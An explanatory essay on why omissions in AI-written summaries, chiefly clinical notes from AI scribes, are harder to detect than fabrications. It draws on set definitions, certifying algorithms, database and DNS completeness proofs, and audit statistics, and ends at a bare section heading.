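# Why omissions are harder to detect than fabrications in generated text

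## Fabrications, omissions and what a summary is checked against

Language models now write many texts that stand in for something longer, such as medical consultation notes, meeting minutes and document digests. Such a text can mislead by including a claim that the source does not support or by leaving out something the reader needed. Researchers commonly hold that omissions are harder to find than fabrications. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, give the usual reason, which is that a fabricated claim appears in the text, where someone can check it, while an omitted fact leaves no stretch of text to inspect. This is a logical argument, and experiments are needed to show whether reviewers actually miss more omissions than fabrications. Experimenters must first define both errors exactly so that they can count them.

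### One conversation, three notes

In an invented example, a woman sees her doctor about a cough. She has been coughing up green phlegm for five days and has had a fever since Sunday. She has no chest pain and does not smoke. She takes amlodipine for her blood pressure, but neither of them mentions the dose. When the doctor asks about allergies, she says penicillin once gave her hives. The doctor hears crackles at the base of her right lung, tells her it is probably a chest infection, prescribes doxycycline for five days and asks her to come back in three days if she is no better. They also talk about the parking and her son's new school.

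An AI scribe, which is software that turns a recorded consultation into a draft note, might produce any of these:

- **The sound note.** "Cough with green phlegm for five days. Fever since Sunday. No chest pain. Non-smoker. Takes amlodipine. Allergic to penicillin (hives). Crackles at right lung base. Probable chest infection. Doxycycline for five days. Return in three days if no better."
- **The invented-dose note.** The same, except that it reads "Takes amlodipine 10 mg daily."
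- **The missing-allergy note.** The same as the sound note, without the sentence about penicillin.

Someone who reads only the note with the invented dose cannot tell that the dose is made up, since ten milligrams is an ordinary amount of amlodipine. But because the figure is on the page, a careful reader can search the transcript for "amlodipine" and find no number. The note with the missing allergy contains no statement about allergies to check. Its reader will notice a gap only if they already expect a note with a prescription to have a line on allergies. Even then, they cannot tell from the note whether the doctor never asked, the patient answered "none", or the software dropped the answer.

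Both kinds of error occur in practice. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and audited the notes. In one consultation, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription with no allergy status. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an answer that is inaudible on the recording, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That error could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

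### Definitions

The *source* is the material that a generated text has to represent, here the conversation. A *fabrication* is a claim in the text that the source does not support; many papers call it a hallucination. The *inclusion criterion* is the rule, written or unwritten, that decides which facts from the source belong in the text. An *omission* is a fact that the inclusion criterion requires but the text lacks. A text is *faithful* when the source supports every claim in it, and *complete* when it contains every fact that the inclusion criterion requires. The invented-dose note lacks only faithfulness, and the missing-allergy note lacks only completeness.

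Under these definitions, a text is judged only against its source. If the woman really does take 10 mg, the dose is still a fabrication, because nothing in the conversation supports it. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, the language-generation researcher Ehud Reiter instead describes a hallucination as generated text that is not true. On that wording, a guess that happened to be correct would not count as a hallucination.

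It can also be unclear what a source establishes. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (2026), raters compared summaries of phone calls with the calls themselves. One caller had mentioned confusion and a history of cirrhosis, and the model wrote down hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, which no one on the call had named. The raters labelled inferences like this hallucinations but did not report them as inaccurate. A different panel could reasonably have decided that a call establishes whatever a competent doctor would conclude from it.

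Three sets make the definitions exact. Let S be the facts in the source, R the facts of S that belong in the text, and T the claims in the text. Then:

- fabrications = T minus S (claims that are in the text and not in the source)
- omissions = R minus T (facts that belong in the text and are not there)

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use the same construction for medical summaries. They define a true omission as an important source sentence that the summary does not cover, and a hallucination as a summary sentence that the source does not support.

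Two familiar ratios follow. Writing |T| for the number of items in T, and ∩ for what two sets share:

- precision = |T ∩ S| / |T|, the share of the text's claims that the source supports
- recall = |T ∩ R| / |R|, the share of the required facts that the text contains

Suppose that the ten statements in the sound note are exactly R, and count the invented dose as an eleventh claim.

| Note | T minus S | R minus T | Precision | Recall |
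|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | nothing | nothing | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Invented dose | amlodipine dose | nothing | 10/11 | 10/10 |
| Missing allergy | nothing | penicillin allergy | 9/9 | 9/10 |

The formula for precision does not include R, the list of what the text should contain. Someone can calculate precision from the text and the source alone, but recall also requires R, so it takes more work to check. Leaving out R also makes precision easy to game. A note consisting only of "Non-smoker" has perfect precision but a recall of one in ten.

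The two ratios come from information retrieval, where both use the same target set, so reporting the parking would lower a note's precision. Scoring padding separately is cleaner. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) does this with three scores. Faithfulness is the share of summary sentences with no factual error, completeness is the share of listed key facts that the summary conveys, and conciseness is the share of summary sentences that convey at least one key fact. In the paper's worked example, a three-sentence summary has one correct sentence, conveys three of four key facts, and has two sentences that convey a key fact. It scores 33% for faithfulness, 75% for completeness and 66% for conciseness. At least one sentence must both convey a key fact and contain an error, so the scores can vary separately.

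### A summary must leave most of the source out

For some tasks, R is S. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) starts with programs that must express all the data in a small table as a sentence. Given that a restaurant is Italian and cheap, "an Italian restaurant" is too weak, because the price does not follow from it, and "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" is too strong, because nothing in the data implies that it is vegetarian. A good output and its input each follow from the other. Translation works in much the same way. For a summary, van Deemter still requires the output to follow from the input, but the reverse requirement needs substantial modification, because a summary has to include only the most important parts of the input.

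A summary can leave out most of its source. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) compared 2.9 million sentences from the records of 5,000 hospital admissions with clinicians' summaries of the same stays. A language model labelled 63.5% of the sentences as having no counterpart in the summary, 30.5% as indirectly reflected in it and 5.9% as directly included. The model agreed only moderately with clinicians who labelled a sample, so these shares are approximate, but nobody would call all the absent sentences errors. In the five sets of documents that Bedi and colleagues used, the source was between 1.6 and 12.9 times as long as the summary.

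A measure that penalizes every omission can misjudge summaries, which are meant to leave things out. *Focus On Facts* (2026) tested a model retrained to reward texts for keeping nearly all the facts of their source. On 1,600 summaries of news articles, the correlation between source–summary similarity and experts' ratings of consistency fell from 0.21 with the original model to 0.02 with the retrained one. The correlation was weak to begin with, but a drop makes sense if the retrained model gave faithful summaries lower scores for leaving facts out. The raters of the phone-call summaries often praised them for omitting talk that the receiving hospital did not need.

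All three notes leave out the parking and the son's school, which is not a fault. One note also leaves out the penicillin allergy, which is dangerous. The difference between these omissions lies entirely in R, not in S.

### Hardly anyone writes R down

Definitions of omission in the research literature tend to depend on someone's judgement of what is important. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), for example, defines an omission as missing information that was "clinically salient" and necessary for safe and effective care. This is sensible but doesn't help a reader who does not already know what is salient. In Reiter's view, this judgement depends on the purpose of the text and on what matters to its user, so it requires knowledge of the field. Karkehabadi and colleagues test whether a summary covers a given fact, but say that selecting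 the facts is outside the scope of their method.

Others reconstruct R from people's past decisions. Lin and colleagues train a model to predict which sentences of a record a clinician would have included in the summary. The model presumably also learns to leave out whatever those clinicians habitually forgot. Bedi and colleagues use a human-written summary to decide what is important. Two clinicians who independently marked omissions for them agreed fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.85 for hospital stays and 0.72 for consultations, where 1 means identical markings, though there was still room for reasonable disagreement about particular facts.

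Graders seem to agree more about which details are important when the criterion is written down. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two language models graded the importance of the same clinical details without a rubric. Their agreement was 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, a pair of graders reached 0.66. The graders and some of the items changed between the two runs, so the rubric may not account for all of the increase.

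Outside medicine, R is sometimes explicit from the start. Google Cloud's *Summarization automatic evaluation metrics* describes a tool for customer-service summaries that derives its completeness questions from the Google Cloud customer's instructions, such as to state the name of the product being returned. If a question misses that customer's aim, the documentation attributes this to an unclear instruction and advises the customer to improve it.

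### Dropped qualifiers and changed values

Some real errors belong in both T minus S and R minus T. Fox and colleagues found a consultation in which the doctor allowed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note read "500mg up to four times daily". Dropping one word halved the dose, so the note both lacks the right dose and contains a wrong one. By Van Deemter's logic, an output that turns the Italian restaurant into a Norwegian one also contains an error that belongs in both sets.

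The same is true of hedges and limits. Without "probable", the sound note reads "Chest infection", which is firmer than anything the doctor said. In one reference note that Fox and colleagues examined for their work on AI judges, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for three such changes in summaries of scientific papers: a finding about a stated number or share of people becoming a claim about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), a past-tense result moving into the present tense, and a description becoming a recommendation. They found these broader conclusions much more often in the models' summaries than in summaries by human experts. Participants in *Generics in science communication* (2026) judged unqualified general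 conclusions to be more widely applicable than the same kind of conclusion in the past tense.

Whether a lost qualifier counts as a fabrication or an omission depends on how finely the source is divided into facts. If "probably a chest infection" is a single fact, then "chest infection" is a different claim that the source does not support. If the uncertainty is a separate fact, it is missing from T. Researchers differ on this. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts lost detail as an omission, such as "antibiotic given" where the record has "ceftriaxone 1 g q24h". Lin and colleagues label a record sentence as indirectly related if it supports a summary's claim and only adds a value or a time. Their detector flags only sentences with no relation to the summary, so it would not flag the missing antibiotic details.

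American securities law distinguishes a pure omission, which is silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning, from a half-truth, which is a statement made misleading by what it leaves out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court of the United States held that failing to disclose required information cannot support a private suit under one anti-fraud rule unless the failure makes a statement misleading. SCOTUSblog summarises the example in Justice Sotomayor's opinion: a child who has eaten a whole cake commits a pure omission if he says nothing about it, but tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert.

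By that test, the note that omits the allergy is worse than it looks. Every sentence in it is true and none lacks a qualifier, but if the clinic's notes always list allergies, a colleague will assume the patient has none. Similarly, Van Deemter points out that listeners who hear no mention of a hurricane in a weather forecast conclude that none is coming.

### Facts that survive in part

Suppose the missing-allergy note ended with "Doxycycline for five days, as penicillin gives her hives." The note would still lack its allergy line, but it would mention the allergy. It has an omission if R requires the allergy to appear under the heading where the next doctor will look, but not if R only requires it to appear somewhere in the note.

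This happens often because clinical notes tend to repeat facts. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in notes they had verified and found 32% of them in more than one place. They then tried to build test notes in which a chosen fact was wholly absent, but only 71 of 126 attempts passed verification, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. So they also built notes with partial removals and classified them by what remained. A "fragment trace" leaves a piece of the original statement or its immediate neighbour, and a "restatement trace" leaves a second, independent mention, usually under another heading. Both count as omissions in that benchmark. In the same researchers' audit of commercial scribes, however, the reviewing models often rejected a reported error because the note stated the fact elsewhere. Either choice is defensible, but the two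 sets of counts measure slightly different things.

### Advice with no source

If the woman with the cough had typed her symptoms into a chatbot and asked what to do, her message would be an input but not a source to check the answer against, because it wouldn't contain the right advice. For open-ended text like this, Van Deemter suggests asking whether the output is true, rather than whether it follows from the input, and whether it is informative enough for its use, rather than whether it covers the input. He doubts that anyone can always answer these questions objectively.

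Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, answered them by building R from scratch. They took 100 cases modelled on real requests from primary-care doctors to specialists. Eight language models proposed suitable and unsuitable actions, and the researchers condensed more than 17,000 proposals into 4,249. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. Neither including nor omitting an action rated in between counts as an error. Precision and recall still apply, with more weight given to errors that could do more harm.

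This took 12,747 expert ratings for 100 cases, and R is still imperfect. The automated grader often scored an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it, and Wu and colleagues concede that "error" may be too strong a word for this. The list also started with actions that eight models proposed, so a good action that none of them proposed had no obvious way into R.

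## Why support for a claim is easy to certify and completeness is not

Suppose a clinic has written down its inclusion criterion, so that everyone agrees on which facts belong in a note. A checker can show that "Fever since Sunday" is sound by quoting one sentence from the conversation with the patient, but no single sentence can show that the note leaves out nothing important. The usual argument that omissions are harder to find than fabrications rests on this difference.

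### Short proofs and long ones

A *pointer* links a claim in the text to the source passage that supports it. With a pointer, a reader can check the claim by comparing one sentence with one passage, without reading the rest of the source.

An omission is also quick to prove once somebody has found it. To convince a doubtful colleague that the note that omits the allergy is incomplete, a nurse only has to quote the patient's remark that penicillin gave her hives. The colleague can reread the note in a few seconds and see that the remark is not there.

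No such quotation can prove that nothing is missing. To prove that, someone has to check every sentence in the source and confirm that it either is covered by the note or does not belong in it.

To verify faithfulness, a checker goes through the claims in the text. Completeness is harder to verify because the checker must go through the source, which is usually much longer, and judge whether each fact belongs in the text. If this explanation is right, completeness should be easier to check in translation, where nearly everything in the source belongs in the text. A checker can look for a counterpart to each sentence in both directions. Reiter notes that MQM, an evaluation protocol for translations, includes a check for omissions.

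For other tasks, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is no general shortcut. In its setup, a reviewer checks an answer key, a list that should contain every acceptable answer to a question. The reviewer can name any answer and learn, without error, whether it is acceptable. One such query is enough to expose a wrong answer in the key. But the reviewer cannot certify that the key is complete if they have fewer queries than there are candidates outside the key and no independent information about how many answers there should be or what they should cover.

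The proof also applies to a medical record. Suppose a reviewer has correctly judged 1,999 of a record's 2,000 sentences. The last sentence, still unread, might be about parking or penicillin. The reviewer has seen the same text in either case, so must reach the same verdict. If that verdict is "complete", it is wrong in one of the two cases. Because the reviewer lacks information rather than skill, the limit applies to both doctors and language models.

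Completeness is easier to check in a summary than in an answer key. The reviewer of an answer key has to think of the missing answers, whereas the reviewer of a clinical note, as Fox and colleagues observe, has a source document in which to look for omissions. A reviewer can therefore certify that a summary is complete, but only by going through the whole source.

Chen and colleagues also show that when reviewers delete unsupported claims without adding anything, the text's precision rises but its recall stays the same, however many rounds of deletion they do.

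### Certificates in computing

Programmers face a similar problem when they rely on the output of a program they cannot fully inspect. One solution is for the program to supply a *certificate*, which is evidence that makes its answer easy to check. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the idea with a program that decides whether a network of points and lines is bipartite, meaning that every point can be coloured red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one.

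If the program finds that the network is bipartite, it outputs a two-colouring of the points, and the user checks that every line joins points of different colours. If it finds that the network isn't bipartite, it outputs a closed loop with an odd number of lines. The colours would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible with an odd number. The user doesn't have to trust the program, or even know why every network that isn't bipartite contains such a loop.

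Some negatives can be proved without an exhaustive search. There are over a quadrillion ways to colour a network of 50 points with two colours, but if three of the points are all connected to each other, none of those ways gives every connected pair different colours. For most summaries, proving that nothing important is missing does take an exhaustive search, because the sentences of a medical record constrain each other so little. Learning that 1,999 of 2,000 sentences are irrelevant reveals almost nothing about the last one.

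Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied the idea of a checkable proof to software from untrusted sources. An operating system's designer first publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read and write. The program's supplier does the hard work of finding a formal proof that the program obeys the policy, and attaches the proof to the program. A simple checker on the receiving computer then validates the proof, which took between 1 and 3 milliseconds for the network filters that Necula and Lee tested.

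A summary with pointers divides the work in much the same way. The software finds the supporting passages, and the reader only has to confirm them. But a pointer is weaker than a formal proof, because deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes some interpretation, and the pointer leads to only one passage. If the doctor prescribes doxycycline for five days and then changes it to seven at the end of the conversation, a pointer to the earlier sentence will seem to confirm the wrong duration. A strict check of faithfulness can therefore involve a small completeness problem, since someone has to know that nothing later in the source overrides the passage.

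A proof also guarantees only what the policy states. A network filter that stopped without looking at any traffic would satisfy a policy about memory access, just as the one-line note "Non-smoker" is faithful. To certify completeness this way, someone would first have to write a policy that states what a complete note contains.

### Proofs that a list leaves nothing out

Database researchers have written such policies and found short proofs to go with them. In *Verifying Completeness of Relational Query Results in Data Publishing*, Pang, Jain and colleagues (2005) consider a company that hands its data to an outside server, which answers users' questions. The researchers want users to be able to check that every value in an answer came from the company (authenticity) and that the answer leaves out no matching record (completeness).

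In their example, a table lists five employees in order of salary, at 2,000, 3,500, 8,010, 12,100 and 25,000. A user asks for everyone who earns less than 10,000, and the correct answer is the first three employees. If the server left out the employee who earns 3,500, the other two records would still be genuine, and the user would see nothing wrong with them.

Under an earlier scheme that Pang and colleagues describe, the server also returns the next record, the one at 12,100, with a cryptographic proof, based on the company's signature, that these four records are adjacent in the company's table. Because the table is sorted by salary and 12,100 is over the limit, the user knows that everyone further down is over it too. The proof grows linearly with the length of the answer but only logarithmically with the size of the table, so doubling the number of employees adds very little to it. Pang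 and colleagues' own method improves on this by letting the server prove that the next salary is over the limit without revealing it, since the user may have no right to see it.

The internet's domain name system has a similar way to prove that a name does not exist. *Authenticated Denial of Existence in the DNS* (Gieben and Mekking, 2014) explains it with a small domain that contains the names "a" and "d" and nothing between them. If someone asks for "b", the server returns a signed record that gives "d" as the next name after "a". Since "b" would come between them alphabetically, it cannot exist. A signed statement that the requested name does not exist, without naming it, would be useless because an attacker could send it in reply to a request for a real name. *Compact Denial of Existence in DNSSEC* (Huque et al., 2025) still describes signed records that chain names together as the normal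 method.

Both methods need a formal inclusion rule, such as "salary below 10,000". Applying that rule takes no judgement, and once the records are sorted by salary, one comparison rules out every record past the limit. But two doctors can disagree about whether a sentence is "clinically important", and no known order puts all the important sentences first.

Lin and colleagues rank the sentences of a medical record by predicted importance, and their detector checks only the top 100 against the summary. But the ranking is a prediction, so a sentence ranked below the top 100 may still matter. On average, the top 100 contained 52% of the sentences that a language model had labelled as reflected in the clinician's own summary, partly because the average record had about 220 such sentences, too many to fit in the top 100.

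Chen and colleagues found that an explicit rule makes a large difference to language models too. They gave models a list of 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". When three small models listed the qualifying words directly, without reasoning first, their F1 scores were between 0.26 and 0.48. When the same models wrote the rule as a short program and a computer ran it on each word, they scored about 0.98 or higher. Reasoning first also raised the larger GPT-5.1's score from 0.67 to 0.98 when it listed the words without writing a program. In both cases, the improvement presumably came from applying the rule to one word at a time. Chen and colleagues caution that real tasks seldom come with such a clear rule.

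A clinic can still write formal rules for parts of a note. For example, a simple program could check row by row that every medicine in the admission's medication table appears in the discharge summary. But this check would not cover the rest of the record, where a nurse might have written that the patient keeps forgetting to take the medicines.

### A 2,000-sentence record

Suppose a summary of a 2,000-sentence record makes 20 claims, each with a pointer to a passage in the record. If it takes 15 seconds to follow a pointer and compare the passage with the claim, checking faithfulness takes 20 lookups, or 5 minutes. To check completeness, a reader must decide for each of the 2,000 sentences whether the summary should have included it. Even if reading and deciding takes only 5 seconds per sentence, the check takes about 2.8 hours.

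These times are invented, and 5 seconds is quick for a decision that may depend on what happened three days earlier in the stay. But the two totals grow differently whatever the times are. If the summary stays at 20 claims, a longer record doesn't require more lookups.

| Length of record | 20 lookups at 15 seconds | One decision per sentence at 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 580 sentences | 5 minutes | 48 minutes |
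| 2,000 sentences | 5 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 sentences | 5 minutes | 13.9 hours |

The first row is the average length of a hospital stay's record in Lin and colleagues' data. They had clinicians review the omissions their detector flagged in 25 summaries, but did not measure how many it had missed. That would have required clinicians to read the records in full, which was beyond the project's budget. At 5 seconds a sentence, the reading would have taken each clinician about 20 hours.

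The difficulty of checking for completeness may affect what researchers choose to study. Reiter searched the papers from ACL 2025, a large conference on language technology, and got 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission". Reiter suspects that many researchers prefer to study hallucinations because they are easier to work on.

A full reading is also only as reliable as the reader's decisions. A reader who gets 99% of 2,000 decisions right still gets 20 wrong. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians independently label 300 sentences by how far an existing summary reflected them. That should be easier than deciding whether a summary ought to include them, but the clinicians still disagreed on 57. Most of these disagreements were about whether a sentence was unrelated or indirectly related to the summary.

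A language model can make thousands of such decisions quickly. Lin and colleagues compared their detector with a pipeline in which a language model scored every sentence of the record. Based on their figures, the pipeline took about half a minute and cost less than a dollar per summary. But when the two clinicians reviewed the 250 omissions it rated most likely, at least one clinician agreed with only 83. A model therefore largely removes the problem of volume that people face, and the main problem becomes knowing whether its decisions are right.

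In practice, people don't read every part of a long record with equal care. A doctor skips the repeated templates and goes straight to the test results and discharge medicines, and an auditor might read a random sample to estimate how much is missing. Both methods are sensible when time is limited, but neither lets the reader certify that nothing is missing, because the penicillin remark could be in a part that no one read.

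### When a fabrication is just as hard to expose

The usual view is too strong if taken strictly, because not everyone who has the source can expose a fabrication, and a reader can sometimes find an omission without already knowing all the relevant facts.

Support for a claim is easy to certify only when the claim comes with a pointer to the supporting passage in the source. Without one, a reader who doubts "Takes amlodipine 10 mg daily" has to establish that nothing in the source supports the dose. Searching for "amlodipine" is a good start, but it would miss the dose if the patient had said "I'm on ten of the blood pressure one". To be certain, the reader has to go through the whole source, as they would to check completeness. They at least know to look for a dose, while someone checking for omissions doesn't know what to look for.

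A clinic could avoid searching for support by deleting every claim that lacks a valid pointer to the source. This would remove some true statements, but the software that wrote the note would then have to find the support. No similar rule exists for omissions, because they leave nothing on the page to delete. The closest equivalent would be to make the software give a reason for each source sentence it left out. For a 2,000-sentence record, someone might have to check nearly 2,000 reasons.

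Some fabrications also hide omissions. Suppose the note about the woman with the cough read "No known allergies". The note would then contain a claim that isn't in the source and also omit her penicillin allergy. A reader could expose both errors with the same quotation. The false claim makes the omission easier to find than if the note hadn't mentioned allergies, because the reader knows to search the conversation for them.

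If every note must have an allergy line, the software can't drop an allergy without leaving a visible blank or writing something false. The domain name system does something similar. According to Gieben and Mekking, each signed record lists all the types of data that exist for a name, so a user can conclude that any type not on the list does not exist. Required lines only work for categories that somebody thought of in advance. A line such as "Nothing else of note" would be as hard to verify as the completeness of the whole note.

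Fabrications are easier to detect than omissions only when there is a definite source to check against. If a chatbot mentions a clinical trial without giving a reference, the reader has no such source. To show that the trial never took place, the reader would have to search the registers and journals where it should appear, and even a thorough search may leave some doubt. The invented trial may therefore be harder to expose than an obvious gap in the chatbot's advice.

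### Finding an omission without knowing the facts

The second half of the strict view also fails, because a reader can show that a note is incomplete by identifying a single missing fact. A patient could point out that the note omits her penicillin allergy without knowing what else the doctor should have recorded.

A reader can sometimes detect a possible omission from the text alone. Suppose a note begins "Takes three regular medicines" and names two. Either the number is wrong or a medicine is missing. Chen and colleagues allow for this in their proof, which applies only to a reviewer with neither a reliable count nor a list of what the answers should cover. A count can show that something is missing, but the reader still has to check the source to find out what.

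General knowledge similarly provides part of the inclusion criterion, but with less certainty. A pharmacist who notices that a note has no allergy line cannot be sure that the software dropped anything, but knows from training what to look for and can check the conversation in a minute or two.

It will not help them notice the omission of a fact that nobody would expect. Suppose the woman had also mentioned that she spent the previous weekend cleaning out her brother's pigeon loft. Birds can pass on a rare form of pneumonia, so the remark belongs in the note. But notes about coughs don't usually mention pigeons, so the note would look normal without it.

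Readers can also recognise an important fact that they did not previously know. In Lin and colleagues' study, clinicians reviewed 25 summaries of patients they had never treated. For each summary, they saw the ten sentences that the detector ranked as the most likely omissions. At least one clinician judged 141 of these 250 sentences to be meaningful omissions, and both did for 71. The true numbers may be lower, because each sentence came with a short explanation of its context, written by a language model, that could have swayed the clinicians. The researchers also did not mix in unimportant sentences to check how often the clinicians would accept them. Still, it is unlikely that all 141 judgements were mistakes.

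The detector had already searched the record for candidate sentences, so the clinicians only had to judge whether each one belonged in a hospital summary. Judging a candidate is much easier than finding it among 580 sentences.

### The weaker thesis

To find a particular omission, a reader needs something besides the text's individual claims, such as the source, a count, or an expectation about what such a text normally contains. Certifying that nothing is omitted requires a decision about every unit of the source, unless a formal inclusion rule allows a shorter proof. A reader can rule out fabrications with only one lookup per claim, provided that each claim has a pointer to a passage in the source and nothing elsewhere in the source overrides that passage.

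None of this determines which error a particular reviewer will miss. A short proof that a claim is supported doesn't help a doctor who never opens the transcript. That doctor might well notice the missing allergy line but accept the invented dose of amlodipine.

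## How often AI summaries leave out important facts, and why the counts differ

Most audits of AI-written medical notes and summaries find more omissions than fabrications, but their estimates of how common each error is differ. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, cites published fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The studies cover different models and tasks. Researchers also count errors in different units, disagree about which facts a summary should contain, and put different amounts of effort into looking for them.

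### Percentages of different things

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reported a fabrication rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They ran 18 experiments on 25 consultations each, mostly to test how different prompts affected notes written by OpenAI's GPT-4. For every note, two doctors checked each sentence against the transcript. They also read the transcript and marked each clinically relevant sentence that the note did not cover. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Checking for completeness requires reading the full transcript, which was feasible here because the average transcript had only about 110 sentences.

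The notes had nine omissions for every fabrication. The two percentages suggest a ratio of only a little over two to one because the fabrication rate is a share of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. The gap between omissions and fabrications is narrower for "major" errors, which could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

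| Way of counting | Fabrications | Omissions | Omissions per fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences | – |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.80 | 9.0 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 | 3.4 |

The 3.45% is the number of omissions divided by all 49,590 sentences in the consultations, not just those that belonged in the notes. Many of the sentences are greetings, half-finished remarks or small talk, which don't belong in a note. If only a quarter of the sentences belonged in the notes, the same 1,712 omissions would be about 14% of what the notes should have contained.

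The fabrication rate can also change greatly with the unit counted. The doctors found 191 fabricated sentences, which could have affected up to 191 of the 450 notes, or 42%. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency department visits in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. According to a review by Hudon (2026), *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, 42% of those summaries contained at least one fabrication and 47% had at least one omission. So rates of 1.47% of sentences and 42% of summaries might describe equally reliable texts. The emergency department figures also make fabrications and omissions look almost equally common, but a summary with five omissions counts only once.

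Asgari and colleagues' rates are also averages over good and bad prompts. One prompt produced 61 major omissions in 25 notes, and a later version produced none. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the experiments started from prompts in the company's product.

### Frequent errors and serious errors

The number of omissions is a poor measure of safety if most of them are trivial. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes and compared their summaries with the transcripts. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors. Another 7.8% were details with no basis in the recording and 8.3% were details that contradicted it, both of which count as fabrications here.

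Four doctors rated the severity of each error from 1 to 5. Only 5.3% of omissions had an average rating of 4 or more, compared with about 18% of fabrications. But because there were so many omissions, they accounted for 60% of these serious errors. That is about 44 serious omissions and 29 serious fabrications per 1,000 errors.

Asgari and colleagues found the same pattern. The doctors classed 44% of fabrications but only 16.7% of omissions as major, and the researchers concluded that fabrications are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, but the notes still had more than three major omissions for every major fabrication.

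Omissions are even more prominent in medical advice. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before answering. They judged the advice using ratings of thousands of possible actions, which a panel of physicians had made in advance. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

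For comparison, the researchers calculated that recommending nothing at all could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. All the errors in such an answer would be omissions, so omissions will also make up a large share of a very cautious system's errors.

Many of the models' omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Wu and colleagues suggest that both the models and general doctors may treat these as outside the scope of a reply, even when the instructions ask for them. Someone with a narrower idea of what a consultation reply should contain would have counted fewer omissions.

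### Comparisons with human writers

Doctors leave things out as well. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. By Hudon's account, the model, GPT-4 Turbo, made 1.75 omissions per summary and the physicians made 0.86. The physicians made slightly more fabrications, 0.31 per summary against the model's 0.23. Asgari and colleagues also found that notes clinicians wrote from the same kind of transcript had slightly more fabrications than GPT-4's but fewer omissions.

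Clinicians often rate AI summaries as less complete than those written by people. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The median score for completeness was 4.5 out of 5 for the AI's summaries and 5 for the physicians'. Correctness did not differ significantly, and the AI's summaries scored higher for conciseness. HealthDay reports that in another blinded comparison, using five clinical cases, AI notes scored lower than human notes in all ten areas of quality, with the largest gap in thoroughness.

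AI summaries sometimes leave out less than summaries written by people. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) used 70 simulated patient records written by general practitioners. GPT-4 and a clinician each summarized every record in about 100 words, and three other clinicians rated both summaries. The raters scored the clinicians' summaries higher overall, 7.39 to 7.00 out of 10, but gave GPT-4 better marks for not omitting important information. GPT-4's summary had the higher overall rating in 25 of the 70 cases.

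GPT-4 may have avoided omissions partly by being less selective. Raters agreed that a summary had no superfluous information in 92% of ratings for clinicians' summaries, but only 41% for GPT-4's. The ratings were not truly blind, since raters guessed the author correctly about 90% of the time. The raters also gave a general impression of completeness rather than counting missing facts.

In one test of AI tools for journalism, whether chatbots left out more facts than people depended on the length of the summary. For *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025), a team gave four chatbots the transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in three places in the United States. In summaries of about 500 words, the chatbots included about half the facts in the long summaries written by people. But in summaries of about 200 words, three of the four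 chatbots included more facts than the human writers.

The team used the human summaries as the standard, so a chatbot got no credit on this measure for including an important fact that the human writer had left out. The human writers spent three to four hours on each summary, whereas Shemtob and colleagues' clinicians typically spent seven minutes reading a record before they summarized it. A model's summary may well include more of the important facts than a hurried doctor's, but fewer than one that a journalist spent hours writing.

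Several of these comparisons tested GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced. Hudon reads the more recent studies as showing that fabrications are becoming rarer while omissions persist.

### The same notes under different instructions

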